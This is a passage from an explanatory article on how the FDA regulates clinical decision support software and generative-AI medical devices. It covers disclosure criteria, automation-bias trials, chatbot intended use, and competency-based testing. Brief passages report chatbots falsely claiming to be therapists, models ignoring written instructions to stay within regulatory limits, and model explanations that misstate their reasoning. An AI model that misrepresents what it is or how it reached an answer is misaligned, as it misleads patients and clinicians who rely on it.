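- the medical information it needs, with the relevance of each input, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the method, such as an analysis of clinical studies, an expert panel, statistical modeling or machine learning
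- the data behind the method, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data

Trade secrets are no excuse for silence, because the FDA wants adequate background in plain language whether or not the software is proprietary.

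Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 guidance's disclosure requirements were "virtually impossible to meet", and that companies could not tell how to explain a product without giving away its workings. The 2026 version keeps most of the disclosures but accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user and the setting. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most important information first, with more detail available as appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed this, while FDA staff said at the March town hall that the recommendations had not fundamentally changed. Both accounts are plausible, since the topics are much the same but a maker can now say less about each. A short summary is more likely to be read, but it might omit a limitation, such as a lack of testing on patients over 80.

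### Two programs with different disclosures

Two of the FDA's examples show how the criterion applies. The FDA says a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease is not a device, but one that lists follow-up options after an annual mammogram is. Both programs use the patient's medical record and give a professional several options, with plenty of time to consider them.

| What the clinician can see | Kidney program | Mammography program |
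|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clearly identified, with a notice if expected data are missing | Not adequately disclosed |
| Evidence behind the advice | Named practice guidelines, with information on the studies supporting them | Training on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, without details such as breast density, ethnicity or the independence of the test data |
| Reasons for this patient's result | How the patient's details match the guideline's criteria | No information on which variables mattered most |

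The details about test data matter because a model usually performs better on cases it learned from than on new ones. The FDA reasons that without these details, a clinician cannot assess whether the results would hold for other patients.

The FDA's three objections to the mammography program all concern disclosure. The agency does not suggest that the program is inaccurate. Its advice could be better than the kidney program's, and its maker reports a summary of performance based on the cancers that later imaging and biopsies found. If the maker identified the inputs, described the datasets properly and showed which variables drove each recommendation, the same algorithm could apparently fall outside device regulation without becoming any more accurate.

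A program can pass without basing its suggestions on a guideline. One such program uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It shows the patient's figures beside those of similar people in a database, and warns the clinician if several days of data are missing or the readings vary a lot. The clinician can take in everything the program used because there are only two inputs.

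### Why sepsis and stroke alerts are devices

However good the disclosure, the FDA does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions meets criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. Its examples include:

- an alarm that detects a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke or sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), from information about the patient
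- a program that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood tests
- a scoring tool that uses a radiologist's report on a head scan to indicate whether to start a particular drug for a suspected stroke
- a triage tool that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center

All four use ordinary medical information, so their inputs are acceptable. They also fail criterion 3 by giving specific outputs. The FDA might overlook that under its policy on single answers, but it still actively regulates them because of their urgency. A company that sells a sepsis alarm to hospitals will probably need authorization, even if the alarm shows its reasons clearly.

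At the town hall, an FDA official said that an alert can qualify for the exclusion from the device definition if its recommendation meets all four criteria. The FDA has not given an example of a qualifying alert that warns about the next 24 hours. A morning notice that a patient is likely to develop a bedsore by the next day might qualify, since a nurse would have hours to look at the reasons. A company could describe its sepsis alarm as a list for the daily ward round, but if the alarm sounded at 3 a.m., that would be good evidence of a different intended use.

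In 2026 the FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4. The guidance describes two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA has not explained the move, but Congress mentioned reliance in criterion 4, so the discussion fits the statute better there.

Placing urgency under criterion 4 has a practical effect because the new policy on single answers applies only if software meets all the other criteria. If urgency had remained solely under criterion 3, the maker of a sepsis alarm could have argued that its product failed only that criterion and so qualified for enforcement discretion. The change rules out that argument. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the move changed nothing in practice, because urgent software was already a device, but they overlooked the new policy.

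The FDA's reasoning has a gap, because an urgent decision can rest on facts that take seconds to check. The FDA does not classify software as a device for giving drug allergy warnings, which a doctor may see while writing a prescription and can verify quickly. A sepsis alarm that displayed a high temperature, a fast pulse and low blood pressure might be nearly as quick to check. The FDA could reply that a doctor in a hurry may confirm the three readings without confirming that they indicate sepsis.

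Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. Much better evidence now exists, but not all of it supports the FDA's position.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the current guidance. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reported that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231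 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary model's predictions alone and by 4.4 points when the predictions came with explanations. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the effect, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The explanations were heatmaps, which gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the heatmaps visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

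These results apply only indirectly to criterion 4. Software that analyzes medical images already fails criterion 1, and a heatmap explains little because it shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not why they mattered. A written argument or a matching guideline gives a clinician more to evaluate.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in which physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations while diagnosing six written cases in 75 minutes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with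 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. They also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of participants did so. Every physician in the trial could get AI advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate the two.

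*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing disclosure itself. It studied CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and a textbook as its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

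The average does not show how physicians did when CORA was wrong. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably recognize such passages.

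Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small and that they did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. Even so, the result raises doubts about criterion 4, because full sources are what the FDA's cancer drug program provides and its depression program lacks.

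Automation bias is easy to overestimate, because doctors can make the same mistake as the software without copying it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. In the consultations without it, the assistant still ran in the background, but the doctors could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Only the 17-point difference could be due to automation bias, and it was not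 statistically significant.

Experience seems to help clinicians catch the software's errors, though studies disagree on how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, deliberately wrong estimates reduced the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic performance fell among junior residents but held steady among senior ones.

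Physicians may behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart better than chance. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show how physicians would have responded to bad advice. The notes could also have been similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with what the physicians would have written anyway.

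The experiments support the FDA's view that automation bias is real. They offer less support for its focus on urgency, because none of them compared rushed clinicians with unhurried ones. The physicians in Pakistan had about twelve minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. If clinicians miss errors even when they have time to look for them, the risk extends beyond the urgent tools that the FDA regulates.

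### What the law requires a clinician to understand

A summary of how a model was built covers its data, method and test results, and is the same for every patient. An explanation of a single output gives the reasons for one patient's recommendation. Whether a clinician can reach the answer unaided is a separate matter that depends more on training and experience than on anything the maker provides.

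The statute's wording suggests that the explanation matters most. It refers to the basis for the recommendations that the software presents and to a decision about "an individual patient", so a general account of the training data should not be enough on its own. This reading is consistent with one of the FDA's objections to the mammography program, that clinicians could not learn which variables had influenced its recommendations.

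The statute does not require the clinician to be able to produce the answer without help. Such a requirement would limit decision support to clinicians who did not need it. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a general physician might struggle to list the treatments for end-stage kidney disease but could still compare a patient's laboratory results with the conditions in a guideline. The FDA expects the user of the kidney program to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines, which is less demanding than already knowing them.

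The clinician's knowledge still matters for the second half of the criterion, which concerns reliance. A clinician who reads an explanation but has no grounds for questioning it will rely primarily on the software. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment presumably had such grounds, but wrong suggestions still misled many of them.

A neural network can meet criterion 4 as the FDA interprets it. The guidance mentions AI and machine learning among the methods a maker might summarize, and an official said at the town hall that software using a large language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review. How hard meeting the criterion is depends on what the network does.

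If a network searches a patient's record and finds the guideline that applies, the clinician can read the guideline and compare it with the patient's details without needing to know how the network found it. If the network instead combines several hundred entries into a risk score, nobody can retrace the calculation in a useful way. The maker can list the variables that influenced the score most, and the FDA's complaint about the mammography program suggests that such a list would count in its favor. But knowing that age and a recent hospital stay raised a patient's score does not show that the score is right.

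A language model can also write out its reasons, but these may be wrong or may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

A maker might instead offer the model's track record as the basis for a recommendation, telling the clinician that the model was right for 95 of the last 100 similar patients. The FDA recommends disclosing validation results, so a track record is clearly relevant, but it is probably not enough. A clinician who follows a recommendation only because the software is usually right is relying primarily on the software. An opaque model therefore has the best chance of qualifying when clinicians can check its conclusion against something outside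 the model.

### Explanation or proven performance?

Critics of this approach can argue that patients need correct advice more than explained advice. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. On this view, regulators should focus more on how often a model is right than on whether a doctor can follow its reasoning.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) offers some support for the idea that improving a model's accuracy reduces harm even if its users never get better at catching mistakes. In a randomized trial of AI-assisted pathology, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 10% of the model's errors but only 0.2% of all observations. If the model had been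 wrong 30% of the time, as Dratsch's simulated system was after its first ten mammograms, the same rate of harm per error would have affected about 3% of observations.

Clinicians can also reject good advice when they review it. When the physicians in the CORA study were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer more than a third of the time. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between physicians with access to GPT-4, who scored 76%, and those without it, who scored 74%, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians use workflows designed for closer collaboration with AI. These workflows improved on conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* points out that clinicians and AI together were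 not necessarily better than the AI alone.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA went further, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a supervising physician could make care worse. If that is right for a particular task, encouraging doctors to trust their own judgment over the software's can harm patients.

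But these comparisons involve models whose performance someone has measured, and a company can sell excluded software without showing the FDA any measurements. The analogy with drugs fails for the same reason, since the FDA reviews the trials before a new drug goes on sale. The FDA can also authorize an opaque device after examining evidence of its accuracy. For software outside the device definition, a professional's review is the only safeguard that device law provides before the advice affects a patient. Dropping criterion 4 because explanations work poorly would leave those products with no safeguard under device law, unless Congress required proof of accuracy instead.

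So there is a good case for keeping the criterion, but the safeguard it relies on is weak. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, cautions that the assumption of effective and consistent human review of AI output "does not always hold true". Some of the FDA's recommended disclosures may be more useful to a hospital's purchasing committee than to a clinician at the bedside. A committee has time to ask whether the developers tested the model on similar patients, and it can bring in a statistician. The committee's review would not satisfy the statute by itself, because criterion 4 concerns the professional who receives the recommendation.

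Makers could also test whether their explanations work. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to evaluate whether a product meets criterion 4, but at the town hall an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what that testing should show. A company could base its test on the experiments by planting wrong recommendations among right ones, counting how often the intended users catch them, and comparing the results with those of similar users working without the software. If most users followed the planted errors despite having time to read the explanation, the company would find it hard to argue that its product enables independent review.

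## Language models that answer clinical questions

Each program in the FDA's examples does one job, such as ranking cancer drugs or estimating the risk of a heart attack. A large language model has no fixed job, because it generates text in reply to whatever a user types. In one conversation, a doctor can ask it about a drug interaction, a puzzling set of symptoms and a letter to an insurer. The four criteria still apply to such a product, but it is harder to say exactly what the FDA should apply them to.

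Judging each function separately works for a hospital record system because its designers built the dosing calculator and the appointment calendar as separate parts. In a chatbot, one text box serves every purpose, including some the maker never planned. A doctor might type in a radiologist's findings, which criterion 2 allows, and then upload the scan itself, to which criterion 1 applies.

The output also varies. A doctor who asks twice about the same infection may get a list of three antibiotics the first time and a single drug the second. Under the FDA's reading, only the list can meet criterion 3. Hall Render adds that these products may change after release through updates to the model, its instructions or the way it retrieves information. Often another company supplies the model and decides when to update it. The maker's description of its product could therefore become inaccurate within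 six months of launch.

### Three products and their intended use

In its August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA states that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Whether a language model counts as a medical device therefore depends on what its maker intends it for, as with any other software.

A company might offer a chatbot for writing, programming and general questions, with terms of use that tell people not to rely on it for medical advice. The company's best argument that the chatbot is not a medical device is a comparison with a phone flashlight, which does not become one just because a doctor shines it into a patient's eye. The comparison is limited because a flashlight gives everyone the same light, while the chatbot will suggest a diagnosis to anyone who describes their symptoms. Still, the chatbot's ability to answer medical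 questions is only one piece of evidence about what the company intends it for.

The disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. If the company advertises the chatbot's scores on medical exams or adds a page for uploading blood test results, its claim that the product has no medical purpose becomes harder to believe. The company's knowledge of how people use the chatbot also counts. The rule against inferring a new use from knowledge alone covers only devices that the FDA has authorized or exempted, and a general chatbot is neither. Even so, the FDA would probably want more than usage statistics before it called a chatbot a device. In practice it has left these products alone, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

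A reference tool for physicians has an openly medical purpose. It might search guidelines and journals and answer questions with citations. Answering a general question about a disease is much like looking it up in a textbook, but answering one about a particular patient is decision support, which the exclusion can cover if the tool meets all four criteria. Citations help a tool meet criterion 4, although the CORA experiment suggests that doctors often accept a wrong answer when a source seems to support it.

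This maker will find it harder to keep every answer within the criteria. A doctor could ask which drug to give a patient who is having a stroke, and any useful answer would support an urgent, critical decision. The maker can state that the tool is not for emergencies, but that will carry less weight if it also promotes the tool's speed at the bedside.

A health assistant for patients cannot use the exclusion, which covers only software for professionals. Its maker must either stay within the wellness policy or another form of enforcement discretion, or seek authorization. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, took the wellness route in 2024. According to MedTech Dive, it added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that gives personalized wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission. A tip about breakfast is a wellness recommendation.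 But if such a feature also took free-form questions, a user could ask whether a low reading at night is dangerous, and a helpful answer would no longer be about wellness. A maker can avoid this by limiting what users can ask, but this makes the product less useful and less like a chatbot.

### When a model goes beyond its maker's claims

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers focus on uses that do not trigger device rules, such as administrative work, and wait for the FDA to clarify the rules for other uses.

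A company can control its marketing more easily than what its model writes. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. A sales representative's statements can show intended use, but it is unclear whether model-generated text counts as a statement by the company, particularly if the company told the model not to write it.

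An experiment published in 2025 tested whether instructions can keep a language model's advice within the FDA's criteria for Non-Device CDS. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the criteria, told them to comply, and asked for advice in a range of clinical scenarios. Both models met the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they often produced the specific, urgent advice that would make decision support a device.

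Those two models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The researchers also used the FDA's 2022 interpretation, which was stricter about single answers than its current one. The difference matters less for the emergency scenarios, because the FDA still treats support for critical, urgent decisions as a device function.

It is debatable whether the models did anything wrong. If someone describes the signs of a stroke, a good chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance immediately. A maker that trained its model to withhold that advice might be in a better legal position, but its product might be more dangerous. The experiment shows that a maker can't rely on a written instruction to keep a model to its intended function, but it does not show that staying within the criteria is always better for patients.

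### The FDA's two-axis framework

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content, such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper is not draft or final guidance. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA says it is not setting expectations for the evidence in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal authority.

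The FDA's discussion paper also does not settle which functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for many developers. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its oversight, but it does not say which, so a company cannot tell from the framework whether its chatbot is a device.

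For software that is a device, one axis runs from non-directive information through action-directing information and supervised action to full autonomy, and the other ranks the harm that a wrong output could cause. Innolitics and Crowell & Moring report several of the paper's examples:

| Example | What the device does | How it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Low |
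| Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Gives information | High |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Gives information | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Below the stroke example |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts autonomously | Above the strep example |

A man who reads that his chest pain is probably indigestion may stay at home with a heart attack. A maker might still describe the advice as only information, since the software does not treat anyone. That use of "information" is broader than "inform" in the IMDRF's older scale, where the lowest level covers only output that will not trigger action soon. The advice is meant to affect what someone does in the next few minutes, so it would rank above the lowest level there too.

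The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" and "should". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants many changes to the framework, agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. For example, someone who reads that they can safely skip tonight's insulin will probably skip it before they next see a doctor.

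Conversations are harder to rank because they change as they go. A user may start with a general question about headaches and end up with advice to stop taking a particular medicine. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess chatbots over realistic conversations instead of single replies. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, it would count both overestimates and underestimates of urgency, because a maker could otherwise make its product look safe by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

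The FDA is also considering a higher rank for devices whose users cannot tell when an output is wrong. Patients are the obvious example, but the agency also asks about doctors working outside their specialty. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA considers this similar to criterion 4. Measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests might rank higher for the same reason, even when they don't direct anyone to act. The type of data could therefore raise a device's rank, even though it is not one of the two axes.

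### Testing a device the way medicine tests doctors

A company can test a program that reads mammograms on a large set of mammograms, but it can't test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. The FDA points out that medicine handles a similar problem with doctors by examining them on a sample of cases and then supervising them in practice. It suggests taking the same "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices.

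The first stage is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which the FDA and the maker would choose those that suit the device:

- Safety covers recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, asking for missing information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication.
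- Generalizability covers consistent answers when a user rewords a question, and performance across groups of patients, including people with different accents or levels of literacy.
- Agentic competency applies to systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and includes stopping for human approval before doing something irreversible.

A device can fail the scope test by refusing too many questions as well as by answering too many. This should discourage makers from building a chatbot that gets a good safety score by telling everyone to see a doctor.

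The maker would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. This is sensible because two companies can build very different products on the same model, depending on the instructions and sources they give it and what they let users ask. Experts independent of both the device maker and the model's developer would judge the answers. Another language model could do some of the judging if it were also independent of both.

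The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods in increasing order of rigor:

1. The maker runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs alongside real care, but clinicians do not see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. The maker runs a prospective clinical study, which may be a randomized trial.

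Not every device would need the last of these. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could give different results. A device that only matched the median clinician would be worse than roughly half of them. Such a device could still be a big improvement for someone who would otherwise see no clinician, but matching the median would be a poor reason to replace a specialist.

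The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because people who can manage nine difficult cases of heart failure can usually manage a tenth. Language models can fail in less predictable ways, for example when someone rewords the question. A single model may also serve far more patients than any doctor, so one consistent error could do much more harm. The Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to drop broad language about competency and assess how well a device performs particular tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Performance on specific tasks would be easier to verify, but an open-ended product still has no complete list of tasks to test.

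A model's score on a public benchmark may also be weak evidence of how it would handle a new patient, because the model may have been trained on the questions and answers. The FDA recognizes this problem and asks whether independent third parties could maintain the test data.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. A maker might regularly repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

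That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for requiring less evidence before launch. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected patients, and only if someone can recognize it. If a chatbot tells a woman that her chest pain is harmless and she dies at home, a reviewer who reads the conversation may see a reasonable-sounding answer and never learn that she died. Accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring looks safer for devices whose errors are minor or quickly visible.

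Monitoring also depends on knowing when the product has changed. The FDA suggests that developers of general-purpose models could give it confidential files on how they trained and tested a model and how they will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to a file in their own submissions. This would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make it useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose" anything.

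### What the comments asked for

The FDA asked 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and took comments until October 19. It received more than 500, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering a wide variety of advice. They came from patients, health care providers and medical technology companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

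Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is convincing for problems in the model itself, since a clinic cannot inspect the training data or run thousands of test questions, but less so for problems that come from local use, such as a hospital giving a tool to staff it was not designed for. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

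In a statement on generative AI, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few people would disagree with that, and most disputes are about how to measure risk.

In one of the more detailed industry comments, the Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before ranking its risk, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns against sharp boundaries between ranks, because companies may then design their products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The decision support guidance can already influence design in this way, by leading a maker to pad a list to avoid giving a single answer.

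The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment carries a very different risk from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. That is true, but the FDA is concerned that patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. A wrong answer from the first tool could still convince a patient that they don't need the appointment.

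Some patient advocates want the FDA to go much further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would cover the products that people ask about their symptoms. But the law defines a device by its intended use, so the FDA would have to either rely heavily on a product's design and known use as evidence of that intent or get new powers from Congress.

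Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. Because states license doctors while the FDA regulates products, a state medical board could reasonably ask whether a device is practicing medicine if it diagnoses and prescribes by itself after passing something like a medical exam.

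Companies may wait a long time for answers from the FDA. Covington points out that the agency published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue key guidance until years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products.

### UpDoc and the first generative AI device

One such decision may be about UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. The same article quoted UpDoc's chief executive and described his company as using agentic AI, but didn't mention that the FDA had cleared the software nine months earlier.

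The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and classifies it as a drug dose calculator, according to *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency's database entry for K253281. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) placed it in Class II under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which the agency also uses for drug dose calculators. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the product as SaMD "intended to provide medication management" for these patients.

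The records also help explain the spokesperson's answer. According to the device summary in Innolitics's database (2025), UpDoc works through "deterministic insulin titration algorithms". Titration means adjusting a dose step by step, and a deterministic algorithm always gives the same dose for the same inputs. The clinician sets the parameters. Another Innolitics copy of the record (2025) lists two components, the UpDoc Agent and a Clinical Service, which together support "provider-directed insulin therapy".

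In its commentary on the discussion paper, Innolitics cites UpDoc as proof that the FDA can clear a narrow language model function under a clinician's supervision. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, which would mean that the language model talks with the patient but does not choose the dose. The FDA's classification of UpDoc as a dose calculator fits this description, since a dose calculator does not need generative AI.

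The two statements can therefore both be true if the spokesperson counted only devices that use generative AI for their medical task. If the count was meant to cover any device containing a language model, and Innolitics is right about the conversational part, the spokesperson was wrong. The first explanation seems more likely, but it doesn't fit well with the FDA's discussion paper, which favors evaluating the finished product as patients will use it.

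The conversation can affect the dose even if the model never calculates one. If a patient says her blood sugar was 115 and the software records 150, the algorithm will correctly apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number. UpDoc can connect to a glucose monitor by Bluetooth, which should prevent some of these errors. But the patient still has to understand the instruction she gets, and a fixed algorithm does not help if the conversation is confusing.

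UpDoc's design may appeal to other companies because it uses the language model where flexible conversation helps most, while the clinician and fixed rules control the treatment. A later maker could cite UpDoc as the existing device in its own 510(k). The comparison would help much less if the maker's language model chose the dose itself, because that would raise safety questions that a fixed algorithm does not.

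Other products are not yet authorized, though some are already reaching patients. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given several generative AI tools breakthrough designation, which offers developers more help from the agency during development and review. Two, from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A third, from Modella AI, analyzes pathology images and clinical data. All three use medical images, so none could qualify for the decision support exclusion. Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot. Companies in the pilot are exempt from the requirement for premarket authorization, so they can treat patients and collect data from real use before the FDA authorizes their products.

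## Why some software is authorized on accuracy and some on patient outcomes

The evidence a company gives the FDA depends on what it claims its software does. Companies that sell diagnostic or predictive software usually submit accuracy evidence, which shows that the output matches a reference standard or predicts an event. For example, a company that says its program detects eye disease has to show that it does. Companies that sell software to treat patients usually submit outcome evidence, which shows that patients fare better with the software than without it. If a company says its program helps people stop using drugs, it has to show that more of them stop. The law does not provide separate "accuracy" and "outcome" authorizations.

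### One standard, different claims

The general standard is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which the FDA interprets in 21 CFR 860.7. Under that regulation, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it will "provide clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is for. The FDA judges both against the uses on the device's label and in its advertising (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). This wording does not require a clinically significant result to be a longer life or milder symptoms, so a correct diagnosis can qualify.

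The statute explicitly ties a device's effectiveness to its maker's claim. Congress normally expects well-controlled investigations but lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence. Experts must be able to conclude fairly from that evidence that the device "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have", according to the text on GovInfo.

Congress also limited how much evidence the FDA can demand. The agency must consider the "least burdensome" appropriate way to evaluate effectiveness, and may require only the minimum information that would support its decision. If a company claims only that its software detects a disease, the FDA would have trouble justifying a requirement for a trial that measures deaths.

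Most Class II software goes through the 510(k) route. To be substantially equivalent to an older device, the new one needs the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that it is as safe and effective as the older one. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an equivalent device is placed in the older device's class and is subject to the same requirements. Later devices therefore tend to need the same kind of evidence as the first. If the FDA authorized the first device of a type on its accuracy, the next company mainly has to show comparable accuracy.

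Special controls can also determine in advance what kind of evidence a device needs. When the FDA creates a new Class II category, it lists the risks and the tests, labeling or other measures that address each one. A product has to meet those controls to belong to the category and avoid automatic placement in Class III, as the FDA explained in a 2026 order on another device.

### Two kinds of study

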